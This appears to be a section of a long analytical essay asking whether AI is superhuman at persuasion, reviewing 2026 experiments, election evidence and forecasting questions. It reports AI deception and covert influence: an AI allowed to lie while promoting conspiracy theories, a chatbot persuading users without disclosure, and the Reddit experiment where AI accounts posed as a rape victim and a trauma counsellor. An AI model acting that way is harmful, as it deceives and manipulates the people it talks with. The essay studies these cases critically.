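The most thorough comparison so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at three universities and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, in which a total of 6,923 paid volunteers held 18,978 typed conversations. The persuaders were 295 people and the AI models Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20.

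The first three experiments concerned ten British policy proposals, such as keeping the monarchy, raising the state pension age and returning the Parthenon Marbles. Volunteers rated their agreement on three scales from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the ratings. Software then randomly assigned each volunteer to an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI that discussed a non-political topic. Nobody told the volunteers whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the volunteers then repeated their ratings.

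The first experiment compared AI with three groups of people: ordinary people from the research recruitment website Prolific, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament run by the researchers, and debaters who had competed at world championships. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, held about five practice conversations each and could earn bonuses of £1,000. AI was more persuasive than all three groups, and Tadepalli puts its lead over the debaters at about 5 points.

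In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters used a coaching tool that showed them how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, which they had not been able to learn from practice. They could also talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in an old transcript. Coaching narrowed the gap, but AI still led by 4.1 points.

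For the third experiment, the researchers hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. They received £140 an hour, a week's notice of the issues and a chance to win prizes. The canvassers moved attitudes by 6.9 points. AI's effect was 5.9 points larger (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5), or slightly less than twice theirs.

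Because one person can be far more persuasive than their group's average, Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each human persuader's effect. None of these estimates exceeded AI's. The researchers aimed for about 1,000 conversations per human group, which would give each coached debater about 23. Estimates from so few conversations are rough, and statistical models like theirs usually pull rough estimates towards the group's average. The result is therefore good evidence that nobody in the study was far better than AI, but weaker evidence that nobody was equally good.

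It is also unclear how close these people were to the best in the world at this task. Competitive debaters train to impress judges, and canvassers are used to choosing their own moment to ask for money. Only the tournament winners were selected for changing strangers' minds in online conversations, and they came from a pool of ordinary survey participants.

### AI at human speed

The second experiment also tested where AI's lead came from. In one condition, the researchers limited AI to the debaters' average message length (51 words) and reply time (92 seconds). Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0.

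The models didn't follow instructions about length exactly, so the researchers adjusted the target every day. If *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* the model's average so far and *p* the share of the data already collected, the next target is

(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

For example, if a model has averaged 60 words halfway through the experiment, its new target is (51 − 30)/0.5 = 42 words, which would bring the final average to 51.

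The limits cut the number of checkable factual claims in an average conversation from about 37 to about 12. Listeners' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points, and their ratings of how well their partner understood them fell by about 7. They found the slower AI more human-like, but this did not make up for the loss of information.

Across all the human and AI conditions in the first two experiments, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once Hackenburg and colleagues took the number of claims into account, they found no significant difference between AI and humans. Their analysis uses the logarithm of the number of claims, so each tripling is associated with a similar gain in persuasive effect. Cutting AI's claims to a third reduced its effect by about 4 points. If the pattern held at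 higher numbers, AI would need more than 100 claims to gain another 4 points, and few people could absorb that many in 14 minutes.

This doesn't prove that the facts themselves persuaded people, because the limits changed speed, length and the number of claims at once, and a partner who replies quickly and at length may simply seem more expert. More information also doesn't help every model. Chen and colleagues gave four models an instruction to persuade with information, taken from earlier work by Hackenburg's team. It slightly increased the effects of three models but reduced GPT-4.1's from 17.1 to 12.7 points, moving it from second place to last.

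### Whether an advantage in volume counts

It is debatable whether an AI that wins by writing more is a superhuman persuader. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, thinks the experiments are decisive and calls the limits on AI "artificial constraints". Chess players don't limit an engine to the number of positions a grandmaster can consider. An AI canvasser won't have to type slowly in real use, and a listener persuaded by 37 facts has changed their mind as much as one persuaded by a single brilliant sentence.

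Persuading a stranger with a large number of claims also takes skill, because the claims have to fit together and be relevant to what that person has just typed. Someone who pasted in an encyclopedia article would provide plenty of facts but would probably persuade few people.

On the other hand, an engine that searches more positions still gets only one move per turn, and it wins because its moves are better. A persuader who writes several times as much in the same conversation is in effect making more moves, and the tie suggests that the AI's moves were no better than a coached debater's. These experiments provide no evidence that AI finds words no human would have thought of, which is what people who worry about superhuman persuasion often imagine.

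Part of the human disadvantage may also come from the chat software. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use AI-generated text, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. The researchers acknowledge that these restrictions may have made people slower than in settings where they can paste prepared answers. A campaign could also have several researchers support each canvasser, so that AI would be competing with an organisation instead of one typist.

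Speech might reduce the advantage further. Fifty-one words in 92 seconds is 33 words a minute, whereas people commonly speak at about 150. A human could provide information much faster by speaking than by typing, and an AI could not speak much faster than a listener can follow.

The tie may also understate AI's persuasiveness, because the slowed-down models still had instructions to persuade by providing information. That approach suits long messages, and a different one might have worked better in 51 words.

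Whether AI is superhuman at persuasion depends on the conditions. It beat every group of humans tested when each side wrote at its own pace, and it tied with the strongest group when both wrote at a human pace. The first result matters more for deciding how to regulate chatbots, because real chatbots aren't limited to a human pace. The second matters more for judging whether AI understands people better than skilled humans do.

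### Persuasion with true and false claims

A lie that changes someone's mind adds as much to the measured persuasive effect as a true statement that does the same. The count of factual claims also includes inaccurate ones. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the humans, and others were far less accurate.

Truth doesn't seem to give a persuader a reliable advantage. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the AI to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and people rated it as more informative when it argued for the theory.

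The truth had some advantages. Arguments against a conspiracy theory produced more large changes of mind than arguments for one, and a later correction could undo the effect of the false arguments. When Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate information, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), the Oxford researcher Felix Simon defines persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and calls influence by deception manipulation. By that definition, a single effect in points can include both persuasion and manipulation. To test whether AI is superhuman at honest persuasion, researchers would have to restrict both the AI and the human persuaders to accurate claims, or check the claims and report honest and dishonest conversations separately.

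### From attitudes to petitions and donations

A lead in changing attitudes doesn't guarantee one in changing behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. AI conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

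The versions of AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that won the most petition signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. With so few combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. But other results also suggest that the two effects work differently. Providing information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for winning signatures, at 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies won the most signatures, at 23.7 points. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already had.

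Hackenburg and colleagues therefore measured behaviour in their fourth experiment, using real money and a cause that favoured the human persuaders. They recruited 18 canvassers from the fundraising firm, whose team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each volunteer received a £1 bonus, talked with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, and then chose how much of the bonus to give to the charity. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve.

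In the June 2026 version of the paper, AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence, a difference of 10.8 pence (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 15.1). AI persuaded more people to donate, and those who did also gave more.

Those figures make AI nearly three times as effective as the canvassers, and in the revised version of November 2026 the ratio is more than three. AI's lead in pence is more reliable than the ratio. Both effects are measured against the same control group, so its average cancels out when we subtract one effect from the other, but not when we divide. The canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anything from 0 to 12.8 pence. The ratio would be enormous at the low end of that range and much closer to 1 at the high end.

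Linch thinks the paper substantially overstates this result, because gifts of fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to ordinary donations. The firm's donors had given an average of about £36.50 each, from their own money. People may give away half of an unexpected £1 bonus to be agreeable, and a persuader who is good at getting them to do that may not be good at getting someone to set up a monthly payment. Still, the canvassers faced the same small stakes and raised much less, so the experiment does show that AI's lead extended beyond survey answers.

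### What remains after five to ten months

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues invited all the volunteers to a follow-up survey, typically about ten months after the conversations in the first two experiments and five months after those in the other two. AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effects had faded substantially too. Volunteers from the donation experiment received another £1 bonus, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much the volunteers donated.

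The follow-up was not part of the original plan, and the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. But the decline is large enough to affect what we should call superhuman. If the canvassers' effect faded at the same rate as AI's, AI's large initial lead of 5.9 points would shrink to about 0.9 after a year, which would be hard to detect and might not matter.

Some effects may last longer. Linch cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. That is a shorter period and a different kind of belief. Many people also talk to chatbots every day, and repeated conversations might maintain an effect that one conversation can't. Hackenburg and colleagues recommend testing this.

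A temporary effect is enough for some purposes. A person has to sign a petition or agree to a sale only once, and a charity can keep a donation after the donor has forgotten the argument for giving.

### Who and what the experiments left out

The volunteers earned about £12 an hour, so the persuaders didn't have to win their attention. The software also chose each listener at random, which makes the measurement reliable but leaves out the skill of choosing whom to approach. The study did not test whether such effects appear in elections.

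All the conversations were in text. Humans may be more persuasive in person, where they can use their voice, appearance and reputation. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research that gives some reason to doubt that this would help much. Political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in writing, and attentive listening did not make video calls more persuasive. Neither finding covers in-person conversations.

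The persuaders were also strangers to their listeners. People often change their minds because of a friend, doctor or priest they have trusted for years, who may need only one sentence to persuade them. An AI could also build trust over months of conversation, but a 14-minute experiment can't show whether AIs or humans would be better at it.

Ten policy proposals are a small sample of the things people argue about. Most people have never thought much about museum policy and can change their view of it without losing anything. AI's lead might be larger or smaller when the task is to persuade someone to leave a religion, end a marriage or betray an employer.

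The human groups included fundraisers but no politicians, professional negotiators or other salespeople. A negotiator has to persuade someone who knows that the two sides' interests conflict. The volunteers lost nothing by agreeing that the pension age should rise, because their answers would not raise it.

Linch accepts that AI beats experts in these experiments but places its overall persuasive ability somewhere between a median human's and a median professional's. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships, capturing attention, shaping what people want and inventing ideologies. None of the experiments tested these abilities against the best humans, so Linch relies mainly on how little AI persuasion is visible in the world. The top human level on Linch's scale is Bill Clinton in a face-to-face political discussion or Henry Kissinger in diplomacy, and no experiment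 has yet compared an AI with anyone like that.

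## Elections, influence campaigns and sales as measures of skill

Votes and sales avoid some weaknesses of experiments with paid volunteers. They measure the whole job, including getting people's attention and choosing whom to approach. Like those experiments, they don't rely on judges, who might be flattered by a system or less skilled than it is.

To judge skill from elections, influence campaigns or sales, evaluators need a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the person or system they are assessing. They also need enough trials for luck to average out, and a way to separate skill from resources, since a candidate with twice the money can win with a worse campaign. Election results and bestseller lists usually provide none of these, though a randomised experiment can provide all three.

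### How many elections it takes to detect a good strategist

Suppose forecasters can predict a party's vote share from the economy and past results, and that actual results vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 5 points. The prediction serves as the counterfactual. A party then hires a strategist who adds 2 points on average. After *n* elections, the standard error of the party's average result is 5/√*n*. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which requires an effect 2.8 times the standard error. The number of elections they need is therefore

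*n* = (2.8 × 5/2)<sup>2</sup> = 49.

That would take nearly two centuries at one presidential election every four years. Showing that an AI strategist was 2 points better than the best human one would take even longer, because each would need a record of about 98 elections.

A national swing affects every race in the same year alike, so working on more races that year reduces the error only up to a point. Suppose the 5 points combine a national swing with a standard deviation of 3 and local variation with a standard deviation of 4. However many races the strategist works on that year, the standard error will be at least 3 points, which is too large to reliably detect an effect of 2. Comparing the strategist's candidates with the party's many other candidates in the same year removes the national swing, and then about 32 races are enough. But this works only if the strategist didn't choose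 candidates who were going to do well anyway.

The number of elections needed to detect a strategist's effect is inversely proportional to the square of that effect, so two would be enough to detect an effect of 10 points. Election results could therefore quickly reveal an AI vastly better than human strategists, if voters can be moved that far, but not one that was only slightly better.

A long winning streak doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because it can also happen by chance. If 1,024 people each toss a coin ten times, we should expect one of them to get ten heads in a row. A consultant who has won ten close races may have been lucky in the same way, and so may the owner of a successful AI. Before crediting the system that turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi with great skill, we would want to know how many other people ran similar systems and lost their money. Evaluators can avoid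 this selection effect by naming, before the contests begin, the system they will assess.

### Leaders who died in office

Chance occasionally provides a counterfactual. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) tested whether national leaders affect economic growth by comparing growth in the years before and after a leader died in office from illness or an accident. They found 57 such cases since the Second World War. They used these deaths because their timing has little to do with the economy. Other changes of leader are harder to interpret, since a recession often brings the old leader down and the economy might have recovered anyway.

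A successor may be better or worse than the leader who died, so the average change in growth could be zero even if leaders matter a great deal. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether growth changed more than usual, in either direction, after a leader's death, and found that it did. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation difference in leaders' quality changes annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points. The effect was strongest in autocracies, and they found no clear effect in democracies.

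This is evidence that how well a leader governs can affect a country's economy. It doesn't identify the best leader, because each leader's death provides only one change in growth to study, and that change could be luck. Researchers might one day study AI advisers similarly, for example by comparing governments' decisions before and after a supplier's bankruptcy cut off their access. They would need many such cases to learn whether advisers matter, and far more to rank them.

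### The same songs in parallel markets

A hit song may sell millions of copies, but those sales aren't independent trials of its quality, because buyers can be influenced by what others have bought. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) showed this in an experiment known as Music Lab. More than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest were divided at random among eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song.

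All eight worlds began with the same songs and no downloads, but they produced different hits. Popular songs were also more popular, and unpopular songs less popular, than among visitors who couldn't see download counts. If we measure quality by those visitors' choices, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the others could finish almost anywhere. "Lockdown" by 52 Metro ranked 26th for quality, but it came first in one world and 40th in another.

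Early downloads attracted later ones, so the visitors' choices were not independent trials. A real song has only one market, and its millions of sales may mostly reflect whether it got ahead in the first week. Chart positions can still separate very good songs from very bad ones, but they are much less reliable for deciding whether a machine's best song is better than the best human one.

### AI songs and books on the charts

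In November 2025, "Walk My Walk", by an AI-generated act called Breaking Rust, reached first place on Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart. Few people still buy downloads, so about 3,000 sales were enough to come first. Many news reports said an AI song had topped the country charts, but selling more country downloads than any human competitor that week is a much smaller achievement than being the most popular country song.

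Official charts can also understate what AI has achieved. In January 2026 a largely AI-generated song credited to an artist called Jacub reached the top of Spotify's Swedish chart, but the organisers of Sweden's official chart excluded it. The song's producers said that experienced human songwriters had worked on it, so its popularity on Spotify can't be attributed to AI alone.

The number of failures matters too. Deezer, a streaming service, reported in November 2025 that it was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, roughly a third of its new music. At that rate, it would receive about 18 million in a year, and a few hits would be weak evidence about the typical AI song. Deezer put these tracks' share of listening at about 0.5% and judged that up to 70% of those plays were fraudulent, with bots playing the songs to collect royalties.

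Book rankings have the same problem, because a book can rank highly without anyone enjoying it. In 2023 Vice reported that AI-generated nonsense had filled much of an Amazon bestseller list for young-adult romance, probably because bots were turning the pages.

Sales can also come from quantity. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that a romance novelist known as Coral Hart had used AI to publish more than 200 novels in a year. Together they sold about 50,000 copies, or around 250 each. No human could write that many novels in a year without AI, but many human novelists sell more copies of each book. Whether this counts as superhuman depends, as with canvassing, on whether the task is to produce one book or a whole catalogue.

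### What the 2026 midterms show about AI advertising

Tadepalli argues that if AI were superhuman at persuasion outside the laboratory, its effects should have been visible in the American midterm elections of November 2026, since every campaign had access to it. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times the amount spent in the 2024 cycle (Deck 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads, and the Republicans lost heavily. After the election, Republican strategists admitted that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in advertising (Javaid 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*).

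The party that spent more on AI ads might have lost by even more without them. AI ads also made up less than 3% of total ad spending for the election, which Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put above $7 billion. Even if they were three times as effective per dollar as other ads, they would account for only about 8% of advertising's total effect.

The two parties also made different choices about AI ads, which makes them hard to compare. Political Wire's *Democrats Are Betting GOP's AI Ads Will Backfire* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that Democrats were avoiding AI ads and presenting the Republicans' use of them as a sign of dishonesty. If some voters agreed, the ads' content could have persuaded people even as the use of AI put them off, much as readers rate a story lower when they think a machine wrote it. James Talarico, the Democrat who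 won the Senate race in Texas, was one of the candidates deepfakes (realistic AI fakes of real people) targeted most. His win could mean that the fakes backfired, or just that Republicans aimed them at an opponent who was already doing well.

More importantly, these ads don't test the ability that the experiments measured. AI outperformed human experts in conversations where it could answer objections. A video can't answer a viewer's objections, and a human strategist may have chosen its message and used AI only to make the pictures.

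### Why the polling error is weak evidence

Tadepalli's most general argument is that if AI messages had changed many minds late in the campaign, the side that sent most of them should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the Democrats, who sent fewer of the messages, did better than predicted.

The error was not very unusual. Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, calculates that Democrats beat their polling averages from the last three weeks by 3.5 points on average. The typical error since 1998, in either direction, is about 2.8 points. An AI effect of a point or two in the Republicans' favour could easily go undetected within an error of that size.

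Morris attributes most of the error to pollsters' assumptions about who would vote. In Morris's September and October polls, people who said they would definitely vote favoured the Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the party's projected lead of 14 points in the national House vote. The final poll, which used a model of likely voters, put the lead at 12. So the pollsters seem to have reached the right people but given some of them too little weight. This counts against a large late swing to the Republicans, since definite voters' preferences hardly changed. But the polls would already have reflected any opinions that AI changed in the summer, so the test could detect only effects from the last few weeks.

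Results in individual states also don't make clear whether advertising helped Democrats beat their polls. They did so by almost 10 points in Georgia's Senate race, where 93% of the advertising spending in late October was on their side, and by about 9 in North Carolina's, where 84% was. But they also beat their polls by about 9 points in Texas, where they had only a third of the spending.

*AI and the Future of American Politics*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, suggests that the most important uses of AI in these elections may not be known until 2027 or later. That is possible, since campaigns have reasons to keep successful methods secret. But someone could say the same after any election, so it isn't evidence that AI had a large effect.

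### Text messages and the limits of reach

Some campaigns also used AI to converse with voters, which makes them a better test. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that campaigns loaded with approved material and used to text voters. The chatbots could hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters cared about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in a very Republican part of West Virginia, used one to hear from more voters despite being "personally pretty against AI". In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the political texting business expected AI to be revolutionary, while others thought political texts were annoying and AI would not improve them.

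Tadepalli cites one campaign in which only 1.7% of the voters it texted replied to the chatbot. Of those, 10–20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, 1,700 to 3,400 of every million people texted would stay engaged that long.

We can combine this response rate with the 1.9-point effect that remained after five to ten months in the experiments against human experts. If everyone who replied moved by 1.9 points and nobody else moved at all, the average shift across the million would be

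0.017 × 1.9 ≈ 0.03 points.

The effect on election day matters more to a campaign than the effect ten months later. With the full initial effect of 12.9 points, the average shift would be about 0.22 points. In an earlier experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36–42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the same share remained here, texting people a month before the vote would produce a shift of about 0.09 points.

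These figures are rough, because changing someone's attitude to a policy doesn't necessarily change their vote, and people who answer a campaign's texts may be easier or harder to persuade than paid volunteers. But they show how a system could be extremely persuasive in conversation and still have almost no visible effect on an election. If results vary by 5 points, it would take nearly 200,000 elections to detect a shift of 0.03 points. Such a shift could still matter occasionally. In 2000, 537 votes out of almost six million decided Florida's presidential result, and 0.03% of six million is 1,800 votes.

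### Persuasion that users don't notice

A chatbot that people use every day already has their attention. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups to test whether such a chatbot could persuade them. One group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without telling them it was trying to persuade them. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to change their minds.

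Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations.

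This is better evidence than anything from the midterms because it has a control group. It also suggests that the persuasive ability measured in experiments is real, since the open conversation had a large effect on the same kind of people. The hidden chatbot may have had little effect because economic policy seldom came up. A company that steered conversations towards politics might have a larger effect, though users might notice.

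A 1-point effect could also matter if it applied to enough people. Suppose half of all voters used one company's chatbot, half of those users disagreed with the company about a policy, and the chatbot moved each of them by 1 point on average. That would shift support across the electorate by 0.25 points without the chatbot being especially persuasive in any one conversation. This is about eight times the shift in the texting example with lasting effects.

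Neither the midterms nor Kalla's experiment matched AI against human persuaders, so they don't show how AI compares with humans outside the laboratory. Human campaigners also change few votes. In 2018 Kalla and the political scientist David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. So an AI that changed hardly any votes might still match the best human campaigners, or even be slightly superhuman, because the task leaves very little room to do better.

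### Influence operations and fake accounts

Governments that run covert propaganda campaigns have more freedom than political parties, because they can lie and invent identities. Tadepalli finds little sign that AI has made these campaigns effective either. OpenAI's first report on covert operations that used its models described five. None scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which measures from 1 to 6 how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The Midas Project uncovered hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chip maker Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China, and Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind.

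OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and clumsy ones are easier to catch. Its first report dates from 2024, when models were much weaker. The Breakout Scale measures spread rather than persuasion, so an operation that changed the minds of 20 officials through private messages would score very low. The reports are good evidence that AI doesn't automatically give propagandists an audience, but they don't show what the most skilled and careful operators have achieved.

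### The covert experiment on Reddit

The Zurich researchers' covert experiment on Reddit came closer to a real test of persuasion by strangers online. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, AI-run accounts posted more than 1,700 comments on r/ChangeMyView, where users award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. GPT-4o ranked at about the 98th percentile of users.

Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and its rules required people to disclose AI-generated comments. In some cases the researchers used a second model to guess a user's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from old posts, so they could tailor the replies to that person. In their instructions, they falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. The AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April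 2025, and after a public outcry the researchers decided not to publish their results.

Linch calls the study unethical but considers it more realistic for that reason, since anyone who used AI to gain power illegitimately would also lie. That is a fair point about danger, but the lying makes the result harder to interpret as a measure of skill, because most of the forum's human users presumably did not invent a traumatic past for each argument. A fair comparison would test the AI against human con artists or forbid both sides to lie.

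Persuasion was also easier here than in most real settings in one respect, because everyone who posted had asked to hear opposing arguments. Ranking at the 98th percentile means about one user in 50 did at least as well. The result is strong evidence that a 2024 model could out-argue most people on the forum, but not that it was superhuman.

### How far to trust the lack of visible effects

Tadepalli thinks experiments test persuasion on "easy mode" because the volunteers have agreed to listen, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and trust the AI as a source by default.

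Linch is less certain and suspects that experiments don't draw out everything the models can do. Linch still places AI below the median professional because it seems to achieve so little in the world. On Linch's scale, a "genuinely superhuman" persuader must be meaningfully better than the best humans in several important respects.

The lack of visible effects is weak evidence about how well AI persuades people once it has their attention. As the texting example shows, even a very persuasive chatbot would have almost no visible effect on an election if 98% of voters ignored it. The lack of effects is stronger evidence about persuasion in Linch's broad sense, because someone who was superhuman at attracting attention and building movements would get a response rate above 1.7%.

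Simon also treats attention as the main bottleneck, and adds that views are harder to change once formed. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. The saving is modest given how little generating text costs, because campaigns still have to pay to reach voters. Cost per persuaded voter is a useful measure of skill because it accounts for resources, but it still depends on how receptive the voters are.

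A direct test would give an AI system and a leading human team the same budget and randomly chosen lists of people to approach, with a third list as a control group. Secret ballots would make this difficult in an election, since researchers could only see district totals or ask people how they had voted.

Sales teams could run such a test more easily. If a company's best human salesperson persuades 10% of potential customers to buy and an AI system persuades 12%, each would need to approach about 3,800 randomly assigned customers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing how much customers spend would require more customers, because a few large orders can outweigh hundreds of small ones. The company would also have to count refunds and cancellations, or a seller who misled customers would look better than an honest one.

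## Writing forecasts about superhuman ability that can be settled

People can score a forecast only if they can later agree on whether it came true, so the forecaster has to name a date, a measure and a source that will settle the question. "The ten best bots will outscore the ten professionals in Metaculus's spring 2027 season" has all three, because the season sets the date, the score is the measure, and Metaculus publishes the scores.

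In an ill-structured domain, the forecast "AI will be superhuman at X" usually lacks a date, a measure and a source that could settle it. A date is easy to add, but it can be ambiguous. The main experiments on AI persuasion ended in May 2026 and appeared in June, so a question about "the end of 2026" should specify whether the system, the experiment or the publication has to meet the deadline. A measure is harder to add because the choice of humans, task and conditions can change the answer. Often there is no source. Testers regularly publish ratings for chess engines, but nobody publishes a table comparing AI with the best diplomats.

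Careful writers can also make forecasts that are hard to settle. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained human forecasters, but two people could look at the same scores and disagree about whether a small lead was meaningful.

### One forecast, four answers

Suppose someone predicted in January 2026 that AI would be superhuman at persuasion by the end of the year. Here are four ways to settle that forecast. The first three use the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, and the last uses the American midterms.

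| What AI has to do | What happened | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Change attitudes more than crowd workers do | AI had the larger effect | Yes |
| Change attitudes more than elite debaters do | AI led by about 5 points | Yes |
| Change attitudes more than coached debaters do, at their speed and message length | AI's lead was 0.0 points | No |
| Have a detectable effect on an election | Nobody has detected one in the midterms | No |

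A forecaster who gave the prediction a 90% chance would get an excellent Brier score of 0.01 under either of the first two rules and a terrible 0.81 under either of the others.

The election rule is also the only one without a human comparison. A "no" may only mean that the evidence was too weak to show an effect. It doesn't mean that human campaigners are better than AI.

Small changes in wording could reverse this answer. Tadepalli describes an experiment in which AI systems talked with voters before American, Canadian and Polish elections and shifted their views several times as much as typical political ads do. The answer is yes if "an effect on an election" includes effects on the volunteers in such an experiment.

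### Bestsellers and hit songs

Some forecasters have replaced vague claims with concrete achievements. The research group AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about when machines will reach particular milestones. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in late 2023, with about 250 estimates for each milestone. One milestone is a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40", which the system has to deliver as a complete audio file. Another is a work of fiction, of any length, "good enough" to become a New York Times bestseller.

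The combined forecast gave each of these at least a 50% chance within ten years. For the bestseller, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 50% date of 2059 from a 2016 survey and 2034 from a 2019 survey. The news site The Decoder reports around 2038 from the 2022 survey and around 2030 from the next one. The date has moved both earlier and later, perhaps partly because different researchers answered each time.

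Survey dates also depend on how the questions are phrased. The 2023 forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116, although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. Some researchers named the year an event would reach a given probability, and others gave the probability for a given year. On the question about tasks, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. Adamczewski (2024) adds in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to make judgment calls when they fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves.

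AI's successes since 2023 don't settle either milestone. "Walk My Walk" topped a chart of country downloads, which is much easier than reaching the Top 40. The fine-tuned models that beat trained writers wrote passages of up to 450 words, not novels.

The words "good enough" mean that a song or book doesn't have to chart. Grace and colleagues told the researchers to count a milestone as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", whether or not any lab would choose to. This keeps the question about ability, so a boycott by booksellers would not make the answer "no". But it also means that the charts and the bestseller list can't settle the question, because if no AI novel has reached the list by 2030, an optimist can still say that one was good enough.

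Requiring a real place on the list would solve that problem but create others. An excellent AI novel could miss the list because shops might refuse to stock it and readers like a story less when they think a machine wrote it. A developer could get a mediocre novel onto the list by advertising heavily or buying thousands of copies. The first openly AI-written novel might also sell well because readers are curious about it.

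Luck could also produce a bestseller, because a system can write so many books. If each book independently had a one in 10,000 chance of becoming a bestseller, 10,000 books would have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Even a bestseller that owed nothing to luck or promotion would not show superhuman ability, because human novelists reach the bestseller list every week.

Some questions are easy to settle but provide little evidence of ability. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public forecasts, includes the journalist Kevin Roose's prediction that one or more companies would soon claim to have created AGI. A press release could make that true. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* describes a question about whether OpenAI's own risk ratings for its models would rise above those for an earlier model, o1-preview. Settling that question depends on the company continuing to publish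 its ratings on the same scale.

When a question combines several achievements, a low forecast doesn't show that any one of them is unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, considered a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance, though a commenter argued that the summary misreported the answers. Read literally, the scenario requires all four achievements. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be 24%, so experts could give the scenario a low chance and still expect AI to write novels of that quality.

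### Superhuman coders and researchers

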